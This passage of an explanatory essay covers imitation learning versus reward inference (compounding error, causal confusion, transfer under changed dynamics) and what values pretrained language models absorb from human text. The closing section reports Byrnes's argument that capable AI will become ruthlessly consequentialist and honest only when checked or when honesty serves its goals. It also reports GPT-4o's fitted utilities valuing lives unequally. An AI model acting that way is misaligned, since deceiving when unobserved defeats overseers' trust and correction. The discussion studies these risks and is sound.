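- One rule covers every step, as when a single neural network handles the whole task. If each step needs its own rule, log |Π| grows with T and the quadratic growth returns.
- The person is consistent.

People aren't consistent, so the result for variable demonstrators matters more here. Leaving out constants and a logarithm of *n*, the bound becomes

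√(σ² log(|Π|/δ) / n) + R log(|Π|/δ) / n

where σ² measures how much the person's own variation affects the reward they end up with. A walker who passes a flower bed sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right adds nothing to σ², since both ways are equally good. A walker who sometimes dawdles and misses a train adds a lot. In the worst case σ is as large as R. With a reward at every step, keeping the total loss fixed then takes four times as many demonstrations when the task doubles in length.

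Foster and colleagues also show that asking the demonstrator for extra labels, as DAgger does, can't improve on these rates in general when one rule covers every step. They add that extra labels may still help in practice, for instance when the candidate policies don't include the demonstrator's. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's loss as a share of the total reward stayed level or fell slightly as tasks got longer. The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning, whose behaviour is easier for a neural network to represent than a person's.

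An inferred reward has one clear advantage after a mistake. A route planner that knows a driver's destination can still find the way from a wrong turning, even if no demonstration passed that way. But the planner has to know the dynamics or learn them by practice. Sun and van der Schaar point out that both kinds of learner struggle when they have only a fixed record and can't practise. The cloned four-legged robot that did so much worse than AIRL, for example, had no practice in the environment. If practice is possible, methods that use it are the better choice for long tasks with few demonstrations. With a large record and a suitable network, compounding error alone is no longer a strong reason to avoid cloning.

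### When a cue only accompanies the right action

Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a different failure in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In one example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that can see both the road and the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded driving very well, because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking for a while. But it doesn't teach the clone when to start braking, because the light comes on only once the car is already braking. A clone that couldn't see the dashboard would have had to learn to brake for things on the road, such as pedestrians.

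De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the clones' input. Their tasks included driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a simulated one-legged robot hop, and playing several Atari games, where the previous action appeared as a number on the screen. Clones with this extra input performed worse than those without it.

The test on recorded data doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose a driver repeatedly brakes for 3 seconds and then drives for 30, with ten readings a second. A rule that repeats the previous action is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, so it is right on 328 of every 330 readings, or 99.4%. It scores higher than a rule that responds to pedestrians but is wrong on 2% of readings, even though a moving car that follows the repetition rule never brakes.

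The repetition rule does worse when scored on whole drives, because its action differs from the driver's at some point in every drive that involves braking. Minimising log loss will therefore rule it out if the candidates include the driver's real policy and there are enough demonstrations. The danger is greatest when no candidate can reproduce the driver exactly, perhaps because the camera misses what the driver saw, since the previous action is then the best substitute for the missing information.

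As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues proposed first training a network that can act on any subset of its inputs. Each subset represents a guess about which inputs cause the demonstrator's actions. They then narrowed down the guesses either by running the resulting policies and measuring the reward they earned, or by asking the demonstrator what to do in situations where the policies disagreed. Both methods add information that the original demonstrations didn't contain.

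Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla and colleagues (2019) reported that some cars driven by clones stopped and then failed to set off again, because a stationary car in the data usually stays stationary the next moment. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen and colleagues (2020) called such clones "copycats". They improved performance on several tasks by training the network to discard information about the previous action unless it helped to predict the next one.

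Spencer and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argued that the problem is another form of compounding error, made worse because the clone's decisions affect its later inputs. They doubted that tools from causal inference were needed, and found that in many cases practice in a simulator can correct the error without further questions to the demonstrator. This fits the repetition rule, which obviously fails as soon as the car drives itself. It fits less well when the misleading cue comes from the car's surroundings. If every demonstration of braking took place beside a particular billboard, a simulator that copied the billboard wouldn't expose the clone's reliance on it.

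Inferring a reward changes the failure without removing it. Suppose the modeller includes the dashboard light as a feature and infers that the driver wants the light on when pedestrians are near. A planner with this reward avoids the clone's mistake and brakes for pedestrians, because its model predicts that braking turns on the light. If the bulb fails, braking no longer produces the reward, because the reward is for a side effect of braking rather than the driver's actual goal.

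In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from comparisons between pieces of behaviour. Some of these rewards predicted new comparisons well but led to poor behaviour when a system maximised them. This was more likely when irrelevant features were correlated with good behaviour.

Reward inference has an advantage over cloning when the cue is a consequence of the person's own action, because its model of the environment specifies that the action causes the cue. Neither method has an advantage for cues like the billboard. Collecting demonstrations in which the cue and the true cause do not always occur together corrects both methods.

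### When the same action has a different result

The difference between the methods is clearest when the dynamics change. Suppose a person can choose action L, which leads to a prize worth 1, or action R, which leads to nothing. If the person is soft-optimal, the odds of L are e¹ to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, so they choose L 73% of the time.

If the outcomes swap and R now leads to the prize, a reward of 1 for the prize gives R odds of 2.72, and a soft-optimal planner using that reward chooses R 73% of the time. The clone has learned only how often the person chose each action, so it still chooses L 73% of the time. Its rate of winning the prize falls from 73% to 27%.

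The log-policy reward, log π, fits the original record just as well. It is −0.31 for L and −1.31 for R, a gap of 1 as before. These values are assigned to the actions, so they stay the same when the outcomes are swapped, and a planner with this reward keeps choosing L, as the clone does. An inferred reward handles the swap only if it assigns value to what the person values, and the record doesn't show whether that is the prize or going left.

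Even the outcome reward only describes what the person would do after noticing the swap. Until then, they will keep choosing L, and the clone will predict their choices better than the reward does. The case for using the reward is much stronger when a machine has to get the prize for the person than when it only has to predict their next choice.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

One way to exclude log π is to forbid rewards that depend on actions. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine took this approach in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the paper that introduced AIRL. They proved that a reward must depend on the state alone to produce the right behaviour under every possible change of dynamics. They also gave conditions under which a state-only reward inferred in one environment will do this.

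Two rewards that fit the same soft-optimal behaviour differ by a shaping term, c(s) − γE[c(s′)]. If both rewards depend only on the state, this difference can't vary with the action, so the expected value of c at the next state must be the same whichever action the person takes. In the prize example, L and R lead from the same starting point to the prize and to nothing, so c must be equal at those two places. The shaping term therefore can't change the gap between their rewards, and the prize remains worth 1 more than nothing.

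In a larger deterministic environment, the same reasoning applies to any two states that a person can reach in one step from the same state. If a chain of such pairs connects all the states, c is the same everywhere, and only a constant remains undetermined. This condition can fail even in simple environments, such as a chessboard where every move changes the colour of the square. No square there leads to both a black and a white square in one step, so the black and white squares form two unconnected groups. The guarantee also requires the true reward to depend only on the state.

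Fu and colleagues tested whether inferred rewards transfer by moving a wall in a maze and by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, which then had to walk differently. New policies trained on rewards that depended only on the state could do both tasks, but rewards that also depended on actions transferred badly.

Ruling out action rewards is another normative assumption. It is reasonable when people care only about outcomes, such as winning a prize or reaching a destination, but poor when they also care about how they act. For example, a driver may dislike hard braking even if the car stops in the same place, and a state-only reward can express this only if the state records how the car came to stop.

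### Watching the person in more than one environment

Further observation can replace the assumption if the environment changes while someone is watching. Let *w* be what the prize is worth to the person and *b* a liking for L itself. The log odds of choosing L are *b* + *w* = 1 before the swap and *b* − *w* after it. If the person chooses L 27% of the time after the swap, then *b* − *w* = −1, so *b* = 0 and *w* = 1, and the person wanted only the prize. If the person chooses each action half the time, then *b* − *w* = 0, so *b* and *w* are both 0.5. Observing more choices before the swap would only have given a more precise estimate of *b* + *w*.

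Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite theory showing that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to remove this kind of ambiguity if the person is known to be soft-optimal.

Villin and colleagues worked out how to choose the environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain but the environment is easy to change. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's mass or friction, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Their learner calculates how strongly the best behaviour in each environment would respond to small changes in the reward weights. If changing a weight wouldn't alter the best behaviour in an environment, demonstrations there can't reveal that weight. The learner first tries each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly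 picks the one that would provide the most information about the least certain weights.

The learner's worst loss across the available environments provably shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In an environment outside that set, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations are added. This error comes from parts of the reward that matter there but don't affect behaviour in any of the available environments.

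In one experiment, Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. Every method received 100 demonstrations from a simulated soft-optimal agent, then acted in 1,000 environments it hadn't seen. The table gives 100 times the value lost in the worst of these, so lower is better. In an evenly varied set, every pair of environments differs to a similar degree, while an unevenly varied set has some near-duplicates and some environments unlike the rest.

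| Method | Environments demonstrated | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward inference | Chosen by the learner, with no initial round | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward inference | Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inference | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| RIME, which imitates with a single policy | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |

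With demonstrations from one environment, the clone did better than the inferred reward on both the evenly and unevenly varied sets. This may be because a planner acts on every part of its reward, including parts that the demonstrations left undetermined. Reward inference did far better with demonstrations from several environments. On the evenly varied set, RIME also did far better, even though it infers no reward for later planning, and most of the improvement on that set came from the variety of the data. On the unevenly varied set, variety wasn't enough, and choosing the environments carefully made a large difference.

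A second experiment used 100 small mazes with three goals. The learner that chose its own mazes did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The learner that chose its own often picked mazes where no goal could be reached. In such a maze, a soft-optimal agent wanders evenly through the open squares, which shows that none of them is worth more than another.

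The conditions in these experiments favour reward inference, because the demonstrator was exactly soft-optimal, the learner was given the demonstrator's level of randomness, and the environments were small enough to solve without approximation. Villin and colleagues show that if the assumed planner is wrong, the guarantees still hold, with an added error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal.

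### Averaging over the rewards that fit

Often a learner has only one environment to learn from and no good reason to rule out rewards that depend on actions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, asked what the learner should then do in a new environment. Picking any reward that fits the demonstrations is risky, and guarding against the worst one may be too cautious. They recommend planning with the average of the fitting rewards, which they call the centroid.

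If an average counts every reward with values between −1 and 1 equally, it makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. Lazzati and Metelli instead average over a set of rewards that gives each policy the same weight. For a soft-optimal person who can reach every state, the average is, after rescaling, the log of the person's policy, log π. For a person who always makes the same choice in a given state, the average is 1 for each demonstrated action and 0 for any other action in the states the person visited.

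They tried this on a 10-by-10 grid. In one case, the demonstrator moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new environment, every arrow action moved the agent the opposite way. Planning with the average reward produced a policy that repeated the demonstrated actions as far as possible, even though they now led in the other direction. Soft-optimal demonstrators gave similar results.

Lazzati and Metelli compared these policies with MIMIC, an imitator adapted to the new environment, unlike a clone that runs there unchanged. It uses the reversed dynamics to choose the policy whose frequencies of squares and actions come closest to the demonstrator's original ones. The two kinds of policy looked much alike, except that MIMIC gave more weight to squares the demonstrator had visited often, while the average reward treated all visited squares equally. The comparison was qualitative and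 used small grids, and it doesn't establish which policy the demonstrator would prefer.

The result agrees with the prize example, where planning with log π keeps choosing L after the swap. A learner that treats all the rewards that fit the demonstrations equally ends up imitating actions. Reward inference therefore beats cloning when the dynamics change only if someone supplies either a correct assumption about what the person values or demonstrations from other environments.

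### Stopping when unsure

A learner that doesn't know what to do can also stop. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) call this selective imitation in *Learning When to Stop*. Their example is a self-driving car that learned on dry, sunny roads and meets a blizzard. An ordinary clone tries its usual turn and may crash, while a selective one pulls over.

The learner receives complete demonstrations from the original environment. From the new one, it receives only the sequences of situations the same person went through, without the actions. Dashboard videos from another city are an example, since they show the road but not the steering. The learner has to balance two conflicting requirements. It should rarely stop in the original environment, and whatever it does in the new one before stopping should be only slightly worse than the person's own behaviour.

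When the person is consistent, the method keeps every candidate policy that matches all the demonstrations. It picks one to act with and a small group of others as validators. The learner acts as long as all the validators agree with it and stops at the first disagreement.

The danger is that the person's real policy disagrees with the acting policy before any validator does, but a few validators are enough to make this unlikely. Suppose the real policy and K validators were all drawn at random from the same pool. Each would be equally likely to disagree first, so the chance that the real policy disagrees before any of the validators is at most 1/(K + 1), or 1% with 99 validators. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to extend this to a real policy that isn't a random draw. The number of validators needed doesn't depend on the length of the task or the number of candidates. The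 number of demonstrations needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε².

Demonstrators whose actions vary are harder to handle, because two policies can differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. The learner therefore adds up the differences and stops when the total passes a limit. This takes more data, and Goel and colleagues prove that the number of complete demonstrations must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, even for a one-step task.

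The method protects against unfamiliar situations, but its main guarantee assumes that the person follows the same policy in both environments. It wouldn't help with the prize if nothing visible marked the swap. Every policy that fits a person who always chose L would still choose L, so the validators would agree and the learner would carry on. If a new sign marked the swap, policies that responded differently to it would disagree, and the learner could stop.

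Comparing rewards instead of policies could reveal the conflict created by the unmarked swap, provided the learner has an accurate model of what its actions now do. The outcome reward favours R and log π favours L, so the learner could see that its explanations conflict and ask which is right. Inferred rewards keep this advantage even when the demonstrations don't determine which reward is correct.

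### Robots trained on broad data

Roboticists have mostly chosen cloning, and they use far more varied demonstrations than early systems had. Foster and colleagues call offline imitation a dominant approach in practice, largely because access to a demonstrator during training is often expensive or impossible. A typical example is OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters that Kim and colleagues released in 2024. It predicts a robot's next movement from a camera image and a written instruction, and they trained it on about 970,000 demonstrations from many kinds of robot.

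Broad data makes up for several weaknesses of cloning. Demonstrations that include recoveries show the clone how to get back on course. Varied kitchens and lighting help it distinguish the object from whatever happened to be beside it. Variety can even teach a clone to handle the swapped prize, provided it can see where the prize is. If half the demonstrations come from each arrangement, a clone that sees the prize learns to choose it 73% of the time in both, while one that can't see it learns to choose L half the time.

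But such a clone has learned what to do in the arrangements it was shown, so someone has to demonstrate enough of them. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), still lists changes in the task, the environment and the robot's body among the field's main difficulties. A robot that recognises a new cup may not have learned how to grip it, and one arm may be unable to make a movement that suits another. Real attempts are costly, and a failed one can leave the robot in a position from which it can't continue its original plan. Such tasks have a large *u* in Ross and colleagues' terms. Gao and colleagues therefore include recovery, safe stopping, human help and learning from the results of its own attempts among the things a robot needs.

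The case for inferring rewards is strongest when the dynamics change in ways that nobody has demonstrated, but the evidence that inferred rewards transfer to such changes comes mainly from small simulated environments. Google's route model worked on a much larger scale because the road map supplied the dynamics, which stayed the same when the destination changed. A robot handling unfamiliar objects isn't given the dynamics. Until it can predict how its actions will affect the objects, knowing what the person wanted won't be enough, and cloning from varied demonstrations is more practical.

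## Which values a pretrained language model takes from human text

Language models learn from far more varied demonstrations than any robot, because developers train them on text by millions of people. Pretraining is behavioural cloning of that writing. The objective is the same as for the walker's clone, except that the model predicts an author's next token from the preceding text instead of a walker's route from the situation. The objective doesn't include what the author wanted. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers usually post-train before releasing it as an assistant. Many studies of models' values test only the assistants.

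### A clone of many authors

Unlike the walker, who is one person with fairly settled habits, the people who wrote a training set want different things and contradict one another. Suppose half of a collection of diaries come from people who walk through the park on 90% of mornings, and half from people who do so on 10%. A clone that ignores earlier entries predicts the park with a probability of 50% every morning, which is wrong for every diarist and gives a log loss of 1 bit per morning.

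A clone that uses the earlier entries can work out which kind of diarist it is dealing with. After one morning in the park, the chance that the diarist belongs to the first group is 90%, so the probability of the park next morning is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. After two it is 89%. The average loss approaches 0.47 bits as the diary gets longer. In general, the best prediction is a weighted average over authors:

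π(x | text so far) = Σ P(author | text so far) × π_author(x | text so far)

The objective counts tokens, not people, so prolific authors and much-copied documents have more influence on these weights than people who write little.

Much of what an author responds to is also missing from the text. A reporter has watched the match, and an employee who praises a product may be following instructions. The model gets only the text, so it can learn a reporter's confident tone without the knowledge behind it, much as the robot learned a detour around an obstacle its sensors couldn't detect.

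Writing is a kind of behaviour, but it also describes behaviour. When a novelist writes that a character poisons an uncle, the recorded action is writing that sentence, and the novelist may abhor poisoning. But people also explain themselves and judge each other in text. A diary entry such as "I took the street because my aunt lives there" gives the reason that a record of routes leaves out, and a review that calls a character cruel makes a moral judgement. Text therefore contains some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer can't get from behaviour alone. A model that predicts text well has to predict such judgements, whether or not it uses them to guide anything else.

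### Whether predicting an author means inferring their goals

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that the pressure to identify an author leads models to infer the author's state of mind. In his account, an author with beliefs B and desires D forms an intention I to communicate something, and then produces an utterance U:

(B, D) ~ p_agent

I ~ p_intention(· | B, D)

U ~ p_utterance(· | I)

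The training data contain only what people wrote, not the beliefs and goals behind it. But if a text begins by promising the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a model has to estimate what else a person with that belief would think to continue the text plausibly. Andreas claims that language models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, which then affect what the models write. If he is right, imitating text includes something like reward inference, done separately for each document.

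Andreas demonstrated the idea with an artificial encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels. The articles the network generated closely matched this mix of authors, with 31% consistent with the first group, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. A linear classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token.

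The encyclopaedia's authors have beliefs but no desires, so the experiment shows that a predictor can infer an author, but not that it can infer a goal. Andreas's survey of earlier work includes evidence of a network inferring an intention to praise, which is closer to a goal but still much narrower than a reward function. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was praising or criticising the product. The unit's value predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with 92% accuracy, although the network was trained without ratings.

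A predictor also needs to infer a person's goal only as far as that improves its predictions. In the diary example, the label "usually takes the park" is enough, and it doesn't reveal whether the diarist likes trees or fears traffic. Andreas acknowledges a version of this problem: models that learn hidden variables of this kind often get them wrong, partly because the data don't determine what they are. He suggests that annotating a small number of documents with their authors' beliefs and goals might help. In favour of his view, a single network has to imitate millions of people, and it could save capacity by learning one general planner and a separate goal for each author, instead of a separate set of habits for each. But the goals it inferred might still differ from the authors' real ones.

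Recent evidence counts against treating a language model as a ready-made source of reward functions. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied models' answers to questions such as how much a particular person would pay for an item. If a model's answers imply that someone would pay €12 for a book and €7 for a mug, the model should also answer that €5 would make up for swapping the book for the mug. They developed tests for such relations and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the judgements. The answers may still contain a good deal of information about what people want. People's own valuations are often inconsistent, and a good imitator would copy some of that inconsistency. But a utility function extracted from these answers would be more consistent than the answers themselves.

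### Three ways to carry a value

People who claim that a model has learned human values may mean any of three things:

- The model represents people's moral judgements, so that it can tell what they would call wrong.
- The model can write or act as someone who holds particular values.
- The model acts on those values by default, when nobody has asked it to play a part.

The evidence is strongest that pretrained language models represent human moral judgements, and weakest that they act on them by default. A model can represent a value or express it in a role without holding it, just as a historian can understand a religion and an actor can play a believer without believing.

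### Representing moral judgements

Post-training teaches assistants to give acceptable answers to moral questions, so assistants are poor evidence about what pretraining supplies. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using a method that needs no human labels. The method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of true-or-false labels that the model finds mutually predictable. In outline, the score of a set of labels is

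Σ log P(label | its claim, all the other labelled claims) − penalty for contradictions

where the probabilities come from the base model. A contradiction would be, for instance, labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The search starts from a few random labels and repeatedly proposes a new or changed one. It keeps any change that raises the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, so as not to get stuck.

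Reversing every label here would create no contradictions, because "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" would just swap labels. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar case, a planner that pursues the negative of its reward. The model has learned from human text that people put "true" after claims they accept, and this knowledge can favour the correct labelling.

The first test used 2,024 claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday moral judgements by crowdworkers, such as whether it's polite to quit a job without notice. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked the base models directly, the smallest Llama did barely better than chance and the largest was right about 75% of the time. The self-generated labels were right at least 81% of the time for all four models, and were more accurate than the assistant versions of the same models. The models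 evidently acquired this knowledge before post-training, but asking them directly didn't elicit it.

Results varied more on ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral framework. For judgements of everyday right and wrong, the method raised accuracy from 65% to 86% for the smaller Llama and from 67% to 96% for Mistral. On questions about duties and fairness, the smaller Llama rose from about 58% to 80%. The method helped less on utilitarian questions, raising accuracy from 52% to 60% for the smaller Llama, from 49% to 60% for Mistral and from 76% to 82% for the largest Llama.

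Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low utilitarian scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences, but each question only requires judging which of two short scenes is more pleasant. In one example, both scenes are an afternoon of hide-and-seek with a younger brother. In the first he giggles whenever he is caught, and in the second he gets tired enough to nap without whining. Some of the errors may come from pairs that are nearly equal. Still, these questions come closer than any others in the benchmark to testing for a reward function, because they compare how good two outcomes are. The smaller models had learned much more about which acts people condemn than about how people rank outcomes.

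A third test shows the effect of learning from descriptions. Alizadeh and colleagues combined statements of human rights with 213 social groups and counted how often a model failed to affirm the right. The base models failed in 12% of cases, the assistants in 10% and the self-labelling method in 4%. All of them made far fewer errors on statements that a group "should have" a right than on statements that it "has" the right. A statement that a group "has" a right can be read as a description of how the world treats that group, and a model trained on such descriptions may be judging the statement that way.

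Accuracy in these tests means agreement with particular people. The annotators for ETHICS were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset excludes cases on which they disagreed. Both datasets are older than the models, so some items may have been in the pretraining data. The method works only for concepts that are prominent in the base model, so a low score could mean that the model lacks a concept or that the search failed to find it.

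### Writing as someone who holds them

The artificial encyclopaedia also provides the simplest evidence that a predictor can produce text from a particular point of view. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for articles by the first group of writers, 89% of its output was consistent with that group's beliefs. Radford and colleagues also made their network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing the value of a single unit.

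Prompts can do the same for larger models. TruthfulQA is a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With a generic prompt, the model Andreas describes answered about 38% of them truthfully. That rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Neither of these prompts contained information about the questions, so the model could already produce more truthful answers than it gave by default. It produced them when the context suggested an author who cared about the truth. But the prompt stated the professor's goal outright, so the model only had to act on it, without inferring it.

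The imitated professor still got 42% of the questions wrong. Andreas stresses that, in experiments done entirely in English, models capture narrow slices of an author's state. Centaur's simulations of people suggest that holding a point of view for long is even harder.

The ability also applies to good and bad values alike. A base model that can continue a charity appeal in keeping with the writer's values can do the same for a ransom note, and training rewards accurate prediction equally in both cases.

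### Acting on them by default

It is unclear what values a base model would have by default. Andreas points out that we shouldn't expect a model trained on text from people with incompatible beliefs to have a single belief of its own about a disputed claim, and the same reasoning applies to values. Given little context, the model continues the text with a mixture of the authors that the context suggests.

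Asking base models directly about their values gives little useful information. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gave three base models multiple-choice questions about values and recorded the option number with the highest score. In every set of questions, the models chose the first option listed at least 94.9% of the time. The study doesn't count these answers as preferences, because base models haven't been taught to answer in that format.

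Some indirect evidence suggests that pretrained models have default values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on Llama favour language about agency, or getting things done, while those built on Gemma favour communion, or closeness to others. The difference remained when the later training was identical, and they traced it to the probabilities the underlying models assign to words.

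Most claims about models' own values rest on a larger study. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing on 500 outcomes such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They then gave each outcome a utility with mean μ and variance σ², chosen to fit the answers through

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

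where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should prefer x 84% of the time. This is reward inference with a language model as the demonstrator, and its planner is a close relative of the soft-optimal one.

The fit improved as models got larger. A model choosing at random would have circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%. In questions with free-form answers, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Larger models also had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because their pretraining data overlaps.

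That explanation is plausible but unproven, since assistants also share post-training methods. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that post-training can move models in different directions. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning largely sets an assistant's values.

Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and combined the answers. This cancels any tendency to choose the first option, but it also makes a model that always chooses the first option look indifferent between all outcomes. Larger models may therefore appear more decisive partly because they follow the question better.

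A model can also have consistent preferences that people would not endorse. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which hardly any writer would defend. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the consistency but questioned what it means. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, but the study reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from those choices described the models' later actions substantially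 better than their stated preferences did. Since Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences, their utilities may describe a model's answers to questions about values better than its actions.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the assumption that a model's preferences reflect a single ranking with some noise added. On moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, the choices of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b violated strong stochastic transitivity. If a model prefers A to B 80% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, this rule requires it to prefer A to C at least 80% of the time.

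The model used in *Utility Engineering* can produce violations because it lets the utilities of some outcomes vary much more than those of others. Suppose the means for A, B and C are 1, 0 and −0.1, with variances of 0.1 for A and B and 10 for C. The formula then gives 99% for A over B and 51% for B over C, but only 64% for A over C. The stricter test compares the choices with random-utility models in general. From that test, the paper concludes that the inconsistencies are structured and that several rankings predict the choices better than one. A clone of many authors would be expected to show roughly this pattern, but gpt-oss-20b has also had post-training, which could have produced it too.

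### Whether understanding values amounts to having them

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes literally. Someone asks it to get their mother away from a burning building, and it blows up the building, which throws her clear. The story illustrates how much a wish leaves unstated, and why writing down everything people care about seemed nearly impossible.

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had made this problem much easier. GPT-4 could recognise that blowing up the building was a bad way to save someone, and could judge ordinary outcomes about as sensibly as most people. Developers therefore had something close to a function that scores outcomes by human standards, which they could inspect and use. Barnett thought that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky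 worked, should count this as good news that their earlier writing hadn't led people to expect. He didn't claim that it solved the problem of making a system pursue the outcomes the function scores highly.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand what people value. They thought the hard part was getting those values into the system's preferences, which a good predictive model of human judgement doesn't do. Barnett had anticipated this reply. His claim was about a function that people could use, not just about what an AI understands.

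Barnett's evidence concerns representing values and the reply concerns acting on them, so the two sides agree on more than the argument suggests. They still disagree about how good the function has to be. Alizadeh and colleagues built a small version of it by training a reward model on a base model's own labels. It agreed with people on 71% to 75% of moral claims, close to the rate for a reward model trained on human labels. An assistant trained on this reward won 72% of comparisons with one trained on the human-labelled reward. So a base model's understanding can be turned into a training signal. But a reward that is wrong on a quarter of ordinary cases gives a powerful optimiser many errors to exploit, and a much more accurate one could still fail on the unusual outcomes that an optimiser would search for. Barnett's argument is therefore stronger for a function used to advise people or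 check a plan than for one that a system maximises.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes (2026) accepts that imitation has made language models fairly benign but argues that this won't last. He observes that a system can't achieve impressive things by choosing at random, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. The two explanations he knows of that work in practice are imitation of skilled people and consequentialism, in which a system has preferences about the future and searches for actions that will satisfy them.

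Byrnes attributes nearly all of current language models' abilities to imitation in pretraining, and argues that the models are not ruthless because the people they imitate mostly aren't. A consequentialist system would instead look for any means to its objective. If it were rewarded for honesty only when someone checked, "it's bad to lie" would become "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will require consequentialism. He expects that either language models will stay close to human data and another kind of system will overtake them, or someone will change them until they search for ways to achieve results on their own. In both cases, he expects ruthlessness unless researchers find a new way to prevent it.

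To explain why imitation can't be enough, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position invented writing, science and industry without outside data. He thinks the models would have to choose which new ideas to keep by whether they worked, and that pretraining would influence them less as these choices accumulated. If the models instead trained on whatever seemed right to them, their errors would build up, as they do when a behavioural clone has to continue from its own mistakes.

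Commenters disputed several steps of Byrnes's argument. One objected that people invent things, so a very good imitator of people would too. On this view, a model that couldn't invent would be imitating people badly, and its failure wouldn't count against imitation as a method. Byrnes answered, much like the earlier critics of copying, that imitating what people know doesn't teach a model how they learn, at least not in a way it could apply to a subject nobody has invented. That is a claim about how current models generalise, and the exchange didn't settle it.

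Others asked how Byrnes knew there were only two routes. Someone suggested having models think for a long time, keeping their best and most decent work, and training them on it. Byrnes replied that mistakes would creep in and compound, and that he would probably have heard of another general approach if one existed. His second point is weak, since the whole argument depends on there being only two routes.

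The most serious objection is that people are consequentialist enough to build a civilisation, yet most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees, but attributes this to social instincts that evolved in the brain, and says nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into a machine. His critics see two possible substitutes for these instincts. A consequentialist system that starts from an imitation of people might keep human-like goals as it becomes more capable. Training could also penalise deception heavily enough for honest dispositions to prevail, as they may have among early humans who were good at judging each other's intentions. Byrnes thinks a clever enough ruthless system would behave honestly whenever honesty served its goals, so at best such training would favour neither ruthless systems nor genuinely honest ones.

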